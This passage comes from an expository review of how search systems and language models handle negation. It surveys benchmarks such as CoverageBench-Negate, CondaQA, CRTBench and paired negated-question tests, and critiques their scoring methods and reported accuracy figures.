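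Qwen graded each passage separately from 0 to 4, and the fused score decided between passages with equal grades. The order was right for 91.9% of the 1,814 queries where the grades differed, and for 48.6% of the 738 queries where both passages were in the top 20 and had the same grade. In most of these ties, both passages had the top grade, which is reserved for passages that explicitly meet every condition in the query. The human review suggests that some of the ties may be reasonable. In the rest, Qwen missed the condition that separated the passages.

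The better results took far more computing time. On the same type of graphics card, Qwen took about six and a half hours to do the reranking, while BGE scored all of its passages in about six minutes. The workloads differed somewhat, but the gap is large enough to matter to anyone running a search service.

### Meaning or word overlap?

For the 2026 test CoverageBench-Negate, a language model edited documents to support the opposite claim. The results seem to reverse the usual order of systems. Abrishamchian and colleagues compared BM25 with two recent bi-encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small. When the edits changed less than 2% of a document's characters, BM25 scored the original above the edited version in 83.9% of pairs. Qwen3 did so in 58.1% and Jina in 56.3%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. For the largest edits, BM25's figure fell to 61.4%, while the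 bi-encoders remained between 55% and 61%.

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the original from its negation much better than the bi-encoders do. BM25 does score the two differently, but its formula uses only word counts and document length, so it cannot respond to a reversal of meaning as such. Suppose a topic includes the word "normal", which occurs three times in a document of average length, and an edit replaces "will return to normal" with "often remains elevated". The word now occurs twice, and with the common settings $k=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, its contribution to the score falls from 0.77 to 0.69 times the word's weight. An edit that removes no query words can still lower the score by making the document longer.

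The design also favours the original document. The researchers used the original topics as queries and wrote none that the edited documents would answer better, so a system that always chose the original would score 100% on this measure. But the original isn't necessarily the right choice. Someone searching for what happens to white blood cells after an infection could use either document, so a bi-encoder that scores them equally may be working properly.

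TF-IDF scored only 2% on NevIR, where each passage has its own query and distinctive words don't help. A preference for the original in 84% of CoverageBench-Negate's smallest edits is therefore evidence of sensitivity to wording. To test whether any of the three systems respond to meaning, a tester would have to add a query for each negated claim and give credit only when the new query reverses the order.

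BM25's practical advantage was also smaller than one would expect from the 84%. Abrishamchian and colleagues added the edited documents to the collection and measured how many of the original and negated claims the top 20 results covered. Coverage fell by 21% for BM25, 23% for Qwen3 and 24% for Jina. The gap was wider on a second measure, which gives less credit for repeating a claim. Scores on that measure fell by 17% for BM25, 22% for Qwen3 and 25% for Jina.

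### Finding contradictory evidence in medicine

A search for evidence against a medical claim has to find texts that negate it. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system to find both supporting and contradicting research for medical statements. They developed it on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts, using 124 claims with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence. They measured its performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, averaged across claims. The score is 1 if a correct result always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct result always comes second.

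In a comparison by Sahoo and colleagues, one system sent 25 negated rewordings of each claim to a bi-encoder. It scored 0.988 for supporting evidence but only 0.023 for contradictions. Plain BM25, which matches words, also scored only 0.109 on contradictions. Scores improved with a filter that kept only sentences containing one of 23 common clinical negation patterns, before a language model judged whether they contradicted the claim. With this filter, BM25 scored 0.750 and a bi-encoder 0.766. With 64 claims, that gap is the same as one claim going from no right result to a right result in first place. These results support a different explanation from that of Sahoo and colleagues, who blame embeddings that don't distinguish negation and argue for word matching instead.

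The filter cannot find contradictions that contain no negation cue, such as "remains elevated" as a reply to "returns to normal". Performance also dropped sharply when Sahoo and colleagues entered the BM25 version in an official evaluation that searched PubMed, a much larger collection of about 30 million documents. Under the strict standard, human assessors accepted only 5% of the documents it offered as contradictions. Only five of the eight systems they assessed, including this one, found any.

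### Searching for images

Negation causes similar trouble when people search for images with text. In 2025, Alhamoud and colleagues introduced NegBench, a set of 18 tasks and settings covering photographs, video and medical images. Petcu and colleagues summarise its main result as showing that models trained on images and text often did no better than guessing on negated descriptions. Some do worse than guessing. CLIP, for example, succeeds on 11% of queries of the form "no X".

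## Paired true-or-false and entailment tests of language models

Ranking tests measure which text a system puts first. A language model can also answer questions directly, so testers ask it whether a statement such as "Bills are never part of birds" is true. They also ask whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The model picks from a short list of answers, such as "true" and "false". This makes scoring simple, but a model can earn many points just by favouring one answer.

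### Early results and inverse scaling

Language models did poorly on the first tests of this kind. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) noted in *Language models are not naysayers* that the best models scored well below humans on CondaQA, the 2022 reading test with four versions of each passage.

*Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on NeQA, a 2023 question-answering test with negation, did not consistently rise with model size. Other researchers had already found inverse scaling on negation, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

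Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. A model that overlooks the negation gives its answer to the original question, and if there are only two options, that answer is wrong whenever the model knows the original fact. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of the original questions right and takes account of the negation in a share $h$ of the negated ones. If the two are independent, its accuracy on the negated questions is

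$$h\,a+(1-h)(1-a)$$

When $h$ is below one half, this score falls as $a$ rises, so knowing more facts lowers the score. A small model with $a=60\%$ and $h=0$ scores 40%. A larger one with $a=80\%$ and $h=10\%$ scores 26%. A still larger one with $a=95\%$ and $h=90\%$ scores 86%, so the score has started to rise with size. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in late 2022 that inverse scaling can become U-shaped. Flan-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and extra training to follow instructions, reduced the decline on several tests.

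Truong and colleagues also found that training to follow instructions mattered more than size. They tested models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on entailment questions with negation, and most scored no better than guessing, whatever their size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did little better. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, improved on four of the five tests, and improved further when the prompt mentioned that the task required reasoning about negation:

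| Test | Guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-neg | 33% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| MNLI-neg | 33% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| RTE-neg | 50% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| NaN-NLI | 33% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| MoNLI | 50% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

The exception, MoNLI, tests how negation reverses an inference. Someone who owns a dog owns an animal, but someone who doesn't own a dog may still own a cat. With negation, the valid inference is from not owning an animal to not owning a dog. Truong and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT applied the rule for sentences without negation to sentences with it. They caution that its training data might have included similar tasks, which would explain some of the improvement on the other tests. All these scores are per-item accuracy.

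### Models that answer "false" to every negation

Per-item scores can hide a fixed habit, as García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) showed in *This is not a Dataset*. They generated 381,300 true and false sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between words. From the fact that birds have bills they produced "Bills are commonly part of birds" and its negation with "never". They then replaced "birds" with an unrelated term, "human bodies", which reversed the right answer for each wording. Most of the dataset follows this plan, and the accuracy of three models on the four kinds of sentence shows two different habits:

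| Model | Affirmative, real fact (true) | Negated, real fact (false) | Affirmative, unrelated term (false) | Negated, unrelated term (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 96.3% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 99.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83.1% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 86.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 6.2% |

LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, answered "true" to almost everything. Vicuna and Flan-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, judged affirmative sentences well but answered "false" to almost every negated sentence. That answer is correct when the sentence negates a real fact, so Flan-T5's 96.1% on those sentences alone would have suggested that it had mastered negation. Negated sentences about unrelated terms are true, and the results on these showed that the models answered "false" whether or not it was correct.

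García-Ferrero and colleagues also measured whether a model gave opposite answers, right or wrong, to affirmative and negated sentences. They gave credit for a fact only if this held for every sentence built from it, and there could be more than twenty. Flan-T5 passed for 46.4% of the real facts but only 1.2% of the altered ones.

Two English speakers checked 220 of the sentences. Each agreed with about 90% of the labels, but one thought only 20% of the sentences were things a person might say, and the other thought 46% were. The odd wording makes it less likely that the models had seen the sentences in training, but makes the test a poor guide to ordinary conversation.

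### Larger models and closer alternatives

In a 2025 study, Vrabcová and colleagues revisited the effect of model size with newer models, all trained to follow instructions. They took premises and hypotheses from two existing datasets and negated the main verb of each hypothesis by rule, then corrected the results by hand. The premise entails one version of the hypothesis and contradicts the other. The resulting datasets are NoFEVER, which has 2,600 such pairs about facts from Wikipedia, and NoSNLI, which has 6,261 about everyday scenes described in photo captions. Both also exist in Czech, German and Ukrainian, as NoFEVER-ML and NoSNLI-ML.

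All nine models did better than guessing, and larger models generally lost less accuracy when the hypothesis contained a negation. The researchers also counted how often a model gave opposite answers to the two versions. Across the datasets and languages, this share ranged from 38% to 65% for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 79% to 95% for Llama 3 with 70 billion. These figures are upper limits on paired accuracy, because a model can give opposite answers and get both wrong. Larger models were not always better, since a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters did worse than one with 12 billion on several datasets.

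The link with size was strong on NoFEVER but weak on NoSNLI. Vrabcová and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia premises in NoFEVER state the needed facts explicitly, while the captions in NoSNLI often require common sense to fill in what is missing. The labels may also contribute, because a caption about a man playing a guitar contradicts "A man is asleep" only if both sentences describe the same man. Without that assumption, the caption does not entail "A man is not asleep" either, so a model that doesn't make the assumption could be marked wrong.

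Czech was the hardest of the four languages for the models, though translation may be part of the reason. The researchers translated the English sentences by machine and checked a sample. One Ukrainian translation turned "pb and j" (peanut butter and jam) into ice cream with soy beans. Using a test written for Portuguese, Westhelle and Moreira (2026) report in *NegNLI-BR* that many recent open models, including small ones, handle negation well in entailment questions, whether or not the negation changes the answer.

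A model can do well on such pairs by treating any "not" as a reversal of the whole sentence. *Thunder-NUBench*, by So, Lee and colleagues (2025), tests for this by giving the model a sentence and asking it to choose the negation from four options. The three wrong options are a paraphrase, a contradiction that is not the exact opposite, and a sentence in which the "not" applies to only one part. Take "He submitted the report and attended the meeting." If he submitted it but skipped the meeting, the original is false, yet it would also be false if he had attended without submitting anything. The exact negation is that he did not do one or did not do the other:

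$$\neg(P\wedge Q)\equiv\neg P\vee\neg Q$$

The wrong options make it harder to succeed by looking for a "not", because the correct option and the partial negation can both contain one. Models often fail to tell the true negation from these alternatives, according to a later summary by Elkins and Chun, who study how AI models answer moral questions. This failure differs from overlooking negation, because a model can detect that an option conflicts with the original sentence and still not identify which option is true in exactly the cases where the original is false.

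### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

The wording of a negated question can matter as much as its content. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". In a typical question, the premise is that someone must be at a party, and the model has to judge whether it is correct to conclude that the person is probably there. The researchers negated the questions by replacing "correct" with either "incorrect" or "not correct", and "valid" with either "invalid" or "not valid". The right answer was the same for both wordings.

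Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Some of the largest gaps were in strong models:

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5% on yes/no questions, which is too low to come from guessing. It gave the opposite of the official answer 82.5% of the time, as if the question had no negation. It may have overlooked the "not", or it may have read the question as a request for agreement. In English, a person who thinks she will be there would naturally answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that she'll be there?" The scores are consistent with both explanations. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and describe the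 prefix wording as a clearer comparison.

The word "not" does not always cause the problem. Models averaged 56.5% accuracy on questions of the form "Is it not probable that…?", close to the 58.4% for "Is it false that…?", but only 29.2% on questions that began "Does it not follow that…?" The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these results are for immediate answers.

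The test also revealed a preference for one answer regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was "yes" and those whose right answer was "no", and took the lower figure, which exceeded 50% for only 9 of the 29 models. The smallest Qwen 3 model had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, but it answered "yes" so often that it got 99.7% of valid inferences right without negation and 16.0% with it. Its paired accuracy on valid inferences could therefore be at most 16%.

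Some of the low scores may reflect the answer key. If someone might be at a party, we can't infer either that she is probably there or that she probably isn't. "Is it false that she is probably there?" therefore has no definite answer, yet the key counts only "yes" as correct. On negated questions about such invalid inferences, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the key only 24.8% of the time. But the preference for one answer doesn't depend on this problem. When the researchers used only the questions without negation, just 10 of the 29 models exceeded 50%.

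### Tests that current models pass

In other recent tests, language models handle negation almost perfectly. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents CRTBench, a test built from 350 short logic questions, each with four reformulations. One question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks, "Is the ground wet?" The negated version asks, "Is the ground not wet?", which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". A double negation asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet", which restores the original answer. Other versions change the wording but not the meaning, such as by using the passive voice. The model can also answer "Cannot be determined".

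| Model | Original question right | Consistent on the negated version | Consistent on the double negation | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 84.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 96.0% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 93.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 86.9% |
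| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen describe the consistency scores as the share of pairs in which both answers are right. That cannot be correct for Claude Sonnet 4, because its score of 96.9% is higher than its accuracy on the original questions. The scores may instead count pairs whose answers agree logically, whether right or wrong. Either way, the scores set limits on paired accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 got 4.9% of the originals wrong and failed on 3.1% of the negated versions, so it answered both correctly in 92.0% to 95.1% of pairs. The same calculation gives 95.5% to 96.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 97.5% to 98.6% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and 97.7% to 98.6% for o4-mini.

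Questions with several negations are harder. Fifty of the question families have stacked negations, such as a question that negates "cats are mammals" three times. GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in half of these families without reasoning and in 94% with reasoning turned on.

Reasoning also led GPT-5.4 to answer "Cannot be determined" to many questions about "all" and "some" for which the key had a definite answer. This error cut its share of fully correct families from 92% to 20% on the 50 families of this kind. The model made the error on 24 of the 50 original questions and 26 of the negated ones, so negation was not the main cause. On the other families, the model with reasoning got all five versions right 97.7% of the time. Its lower negation score in the table is therefore weak evidence that reasoning harms the handling of negation.

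A harder test requires a model to apply a stated definition of "not". Logic programs, which consist of facts and if-then rules, usually treat "not X" as meaning that X cannot be proved. Suppose Ann attends a meeting if Ben does not, and Ben attends if Ann does not. Two outcomes fit these rules, one with only Ann present and the other with only Ben. Whether Ann attends then depends on the chosen definition:

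- Under the credulous reading, the answer is yes, because Ann attends in at least one outcome.
- Under the skeptical reading, it is no, because she does not attend in every outcome.
- Under the well-founded reading, it is undefined.
- A procedure that tries to prove each statement in turn goes round in circles and never finishes.

For *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated 120 such programs and asked models to apply each of the four readings, 480 prompts in all. Separate software computed the right answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every prompt correctly. The older o4-mini scored 98% to 100% on three of the readings but 81% on the well-founded one, where it often answered "false" instead of "undefined". Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

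This design has the same advantage as a paired test, because the program stays the same while the right answer changes with the reading. On 30 programs whose rules allow no consistent outcome, the skeptical answer is "yes", since a claim about every outcome is true when there are none. Two of the open models got 23 and 25 of these right. The credulous answer on the same programs is "no", and the two models got 3 and 2 right because they mostly answered "yes" under both readings.

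The order of the rules does not explain the two perfect scores either. When the researchers presented the same programs with the rules in four different orders, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 100%. However, the programs were all about the same size, and Bao and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. The test also defined "not" explicitly, which people seldom do when they ask a question.

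### Checking answers without an answer key

Some questions have no agreed answer, and others have none yet. A tester can still check whether a model's answers to a claim and its negation fit together. If exactly one of the two must be true, their probabilities must sum to 1:

$$P(A)+P(\neg A)=1$$

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will not. The probabilities add up to 120%, so the tester knows before the vote that at least one is wrong. Someone who trusted both forecasts would be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the bill passes and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. Only one of the bets can pay out, so buying both at those prices loses 20 cents whether or not the bill passes. Daniel Paleka and colleagues have used consistency checks of this kind on language models that make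 forecasts.

Checking whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1 detects contradictions, but not false beliefs. A model that gives 90% to a false claim and 10% to its negation passes, as does one that gives 50% to everything. The sum also cannot identify the cause of a failure by itself. A model that ignores the negation gives both versions the same probability, so its sum can be anything from 0 to 2. A model that agrees with whatever the user proposes gives both versions a high probability, so its sum is close to 2. To tell these two models apart, a tester needs claims that the model would normally reject, because a model that ignores negation will reject both versions, while one that agrees with everything will accept both.

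In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) applied this idea to moral dilemmas. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that the person either should or should not do something. Their second audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), used the same method on 23 models. The two audits share many models, so their results are not independent.

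Both report how often models endorsed the action, counting disagreement with "should not" as endorsement. Converting those figures back into agreement gives the following rates:

| Audit and model group | Agrees with "should" | Agrees with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models: small open | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| 16 models: US commercial | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| 16 models: Chinese | 37% | 79% | 116% |
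| 23 models: small open | 29% | 20% | 49% |
| 23 models: US commercial | 25% | 60% | 85% |
| 23 models: Chinese | 31% | 73% | 104% |

"Should" and "should not" are contraries, so both can be false, as when an action is permissible but not required. A model could therefore reasonably reject both proposals, giving a sum below 100%. But human coders read 198 of the responses in the smaller audit and found only one that treated the action as permissible but not required.

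Elkins and Chun interpret a sum well below 100% as blindness to negation and a sum above 100% as a tendency to agree. The small open models seem to fit the first description, since they agreed with both proposals at about the same rate, but their answers to individual dilemmas look different. They agreed 52% of the time that the repairman should rob the store and never agreed that he should not. If they had ignored the "not", both figures would have been 52%. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, they always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. These two answers are consistent, though Elkins and Chun cite them as a case of ignored negation.

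The forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" caused some of the apparent reversals. The prompt in the smaller audit did not define what the model was agreeing with. A model might therefore answer "disagree" to reject the robbery even when the proposal was not to rob. The coders found that the stated reasons contradicted the model's choice in 13% of all responses and in 32% of those from small open models. Of the 102 responses counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not actually endorse it.

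This correction reverses the direction of the overall result. Averaged over the 16 models, endorsement appeared to rise from about 28% with "should" to 42% with "should not" when measured by forced choice, but fell from 34% to 26% when estimated from human coding. The human-coded estimates rest on a small sample, but they suggest that much of the instability was in how models expressed their choice rather than in whether they endorsed the action.

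Reasoning helped in some cases. Elkins and Chun measured the largest gap in endorsement between any two of four wordings, including more complicated ones such as saving the daughter "even if" it meant robbing the store. In the smaller audit, the average gap for Grok 4.1 was 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it. In the larger audit, other model families improved less, and reasoning widened the gap for some combinations of model and dilemma.

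### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

GPT-5.4-mini performed very differently on CRTBench and the test of probability words. Without reasoning, it was consistent on 94.6% of the negated questions in CRTBench. On the probability questions, it scored 63.2% when the negation was a prefix and 29.8% when it was the word "not". Some of the difference between the tests is unrelated to negation, because the model accepted only 67.1% of the valid probability inferences when the question contained no negation. The 33-point drop from the prefix to "not" must come from the wording, since the content was the same.

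That drop suggests that the clarity of a question matters more than whether it contains "not". "Is the ground not wet?" follows a short set of facts that settle the answer, whereas "Is it not correct that…?" can be a request for agreement. The logic-program test is even clearer than CRTBench because its prompt defines "not". The moral audits, by contrast, left the model to work out what "agree" referred to.

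The number of negations and the chance to reason before answering also matter. GPT-5.4 hardly needed reasoning for single negations but needed it for stacked ones. Reasoning may also help with ambiguous wording, but Hasan and colleagues turned it off wherever they could, so their results don't settle this.

Newer and larger models usually do better, as in the four-language study and the logic-program test, but a recent commercial model can still be unstable. In the smaller moral audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average gap of 71 percentage points between wordings, compared with 18 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have perfect scores on the logic programs, but neither was included in the moral audits or the probability test. Their scores show that they can apply a definition of "not" when the prompt supplies one, which is easier than working out what a person meant by an ambiguous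 question.

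## Paired fill-in and open-question tests of language models

Fill-in and open-question tests require a model to produce its own answer rather than choose between "true" and "false". To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", for example, a model has to name a city other than Madrid.

### "A robin is not a bird"

An early test of this kind measured the N400, a brain signal that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word. The signal varies with how well the word fits its context. In a 1983 study, Ira Fischler and colleagues used it to show that readers expected "bird" more than "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", even though people with time to think know that "bird" makes the second sentence false.

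*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) used the same kind of sentence to test BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. The test combined 18 nouns with a true and a false category each, with and without "not", to make 72 sentences. Both versions of BERT gave a higher probability to the ending that made the sentence true in every affirmative sentence, but in none of the negated ones. Per-item accuracy was therefore 50% and paired accuracy was 0%. The larger version's top five predictions after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

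BERT did better on negations that people might use. After "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", for example, the true ending is "easy" and the false one is "difficult". The larger version of BERT preferred the true ending in all the natural negated sentences and in none of those designed to sound less natural, though each set had only eight sentences. Ettinger suspected that the natural statements were simply more common in BERT's training text. People often write that quitting isn't easy, but hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree. BERT learned to predict text, so it can give a low probability to a true sentence that nobody would write.

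Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They took statements of fact with a word missing and inserted negations by hand into the templates behind them, which produced 42,867 negated sentences. They counted how often a model's first choice for the blank stayed the same after negation. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a higher probability after "cannot". On the largest group, of about 20,000 facts, its first choice stayed the same 45% of the time, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an older network.

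These models did respond to other single words. When Kassner and Schütze put the word "Talk?" before "Birds can", BERT's top prediction changed from "fly" to "talk".

The overlap between first choices is an imperfect measure of whether a model handles negation, because it includes facts that the model doesn't know. Suppose a model wrongly completes "She was born in" with "Paris". Completing "She was not born in" with "Paris" is then correct, but the overlap counts it as a failure. A low overlap can also be misleading. For dates of birth, BERT's first choice almost always changed under negation, but many of its predictions were nonsense. The test also gave the models no way to decline to fill the blank.

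Kassner and Schütze suspected that models did badly because negated sentences are rare in training text, so they trained a new BERT on an artificial collection with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. If a subject was "good", for example, it was also "not bad". The model scored 90% on sentences it had seen in training but only 20% on new ones, so balancing the text did not solve the problem. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. Classification is easier because there are only two possible answers, but the result shows that the network could learn the distinction when trained on it directly.

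### Separating a missing fact from a missed negation

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, controlled for missing knowledge in two ways. They gave each model a passage along with the question and counted a failure only if the model answered the original question correctly and then gave the same answer to the negated one. In one example, the passage described Jimi Hendrix setting fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop Festival in 1967. Mistral 7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who did this and when asked who did not.

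The trivia questions came in four formats: yes/no, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and open. The yes/no questions negated the name instead of the verb, as in whether "not Jimi Hendrix" had set fire to a guitar, and the model was told that this meant someone other than Hendrix. Negating the verb would have produced questions like "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?", to which "yes" is a normal reply despite the negation.

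Kim and colleagues divided the number of failures by the total number of questions, so a model that got fewer original questions right had fewer chances to fail. In the yes/no format, GPT-3.5 had the lowest failure score, 30.9%, just below Mistral's 31.7%. Kim and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 handled negation more coherently despite its lower accuracy. But it had answered only 75.8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 91.0% for Mistral. Dividing the failures by the number of correct original answers puts Mistral ahead, since it repeated 35% of its correct answers when the question was negated, while GPT-3.5 repeated 41%.

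The same correction gives these shares of correct answers that each model repeated under negation:

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 71% | 57% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 70% | 51% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55% | 35% | 60% | 31% |

Each multiple-choice question had four options, and negation made three of them correct, so random guessing would be right 75% of the time. Llama answered 31% of the negated questions correctly and Mistral 33%, which means both models usually picked the only wrong option.

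Larger models did better. On multiple-choice questions, the uncorrected failure score was 37 percentage points lower for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters than for the version with 8 billion.

Reasoning before answering also helped, though not always. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples of written-out reasoning, and the share of correct answers it repeated on open questions fell from 53% to 20%. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons before answering, still repeated 38%. Prompting models to think step by step lowered the average failure score for all four models in the table, but raised GPT-3.5's score on yes/no questions from 30.9% to 35.4%. A debate among three of the models lowered the average failure score to 24.5%, but a majority vote among the same three gave 46.5%, worse than two of them scored alone.

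### Eight models on negated questions

The 2026 test by Yoon and colleagues is larger and includes newer models. It has 105,048 examples, each pairing an original question with a version that contains one of four negation cues. Of the six source datasets, PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts about the real world, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning about invented worlds, and GQA and PTR ask about images. About half of the examples were set aside for testing. The main score is the answer change rate, the share of correct original answers that change when the question is negated.

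| Model | Original questions right | Answer change rate | Changed answers of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

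The models repeated a correct answer in 37% to 71% of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. Within the Gemma family, larger models changed their answers more often. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, knew more of the original answers than the others, but neither changed its answers most often.

These averages give each dataset the same weight, although SynthWorlds supplied only 840 examples and PopQA supplied 37,426. Both commercial models did worst on SynthWorlds, with answer change rates of 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 34.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Leaving it out raises their averages to 51.3% and 65.3%, so it accounts for only a little of the failure. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on GQA's questions about photographs, at 73.7%.

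Claude Sonnet 5 scored perfectly on the logic programs, but to answer an open question it must also work out what the user wants and then find an alternative.

The scores depend heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B repeated 39% of its correct answers on the open questions of Kim and colleagues, but 57% on PopQA and 71% on average in the newer test. One reason may be that the earlier test supplied a passage, which often contained other names to choose from. Another may be that Kim and colleagues let models choose words partly at random, which can change an answer even if the model ignores the negation, whereas Yoon and colleagues had the open models always take the most probable next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated 31% of its answers in one test and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 40% in the other, but because the tests differ, these scores don't show that Claude models got worse.

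Yoon and colleagues do not specify whether the two commercial models could reason before answering, so those models' scores may reflect immediate answers or failures that persisted despite reasoning. The difference matters because reasoning cut the Qwen model's repetitions by more than half in the 2025 study. Neither commercial model is the strongest available in December 2026, so their scores can't show how the strongest models would do.

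GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether answers had changed, including its own. Its judgements closely matched human judgements, but that comparison used answers from Gemma 3 12B, so it did not test whether GPT-5.6 Luna favours its own answers. Any such bias is probably small, because deciding whether two answers are the same, such as "Madrid" and "the city of Madrid", leaves little room for favouritism.

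### When models repeat themselves

Yoon and colleagues found that, averaged over the six open models, the answer change rate on negated questions fell as confidence in the original answer rose, although the pattern varied from model to model. They measured confidence by the average log-probability that a model gave to the pieces of its original answer. One might expect the opposite result, because a confident original answer makes it clearer which answer to exclude.

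This could happen if "not" weakens the original answer by a limited amount. Suppose it divides the odds of the original answer over its closest rival by 10. If the original answer starts at 60% probability and the rival at 20%, the odds fall from 3:1 to 0.3:1, and the rival wins. If they start at 98% and 1%, the odds fall from 98:1 to 9.8:1, and the model repeats the original answer. The study of these models' internals by Yoon and colleagues supports this kind of explanation.

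Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. Models failed more often when the original answer was popular, and Llama's failure score varied by 31 percentage points across the range of popularity. They suggest that training text contains so many affirmative statements about popular things that models learn a shortcut to the usual answer. Their scoring method could also explain some of the increase, if models answered more of the original questions about popular things correctly.

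Models also tend to repeat certain answers to negated questions. A model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a country's capital will be right about Spain but wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues identified each model's most common negated answer for each type of question. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, the answer change rate was lower when this common answer was also the original answer. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate was 34.2% when the two matched and 53.2% when they didn't.

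That comparison is partly circular because the researchers identified the favourites from the same answers they were scoring. If a model repeats one original answer for all four negation cues, that answer can become the most common one, and therefore the favourite, in a small group of questions. The favourite then matches the original answer because the model repeated it. Identifying favourites from a separate set of questions would remove this problem.

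### Would a person answer "Madrid"?

*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) found that larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on negated prompts. It suggested that large models treat the negation word as a grammatical error and continue as if the text were affirmative. A model might similarly treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a mistake because the question is so odd.

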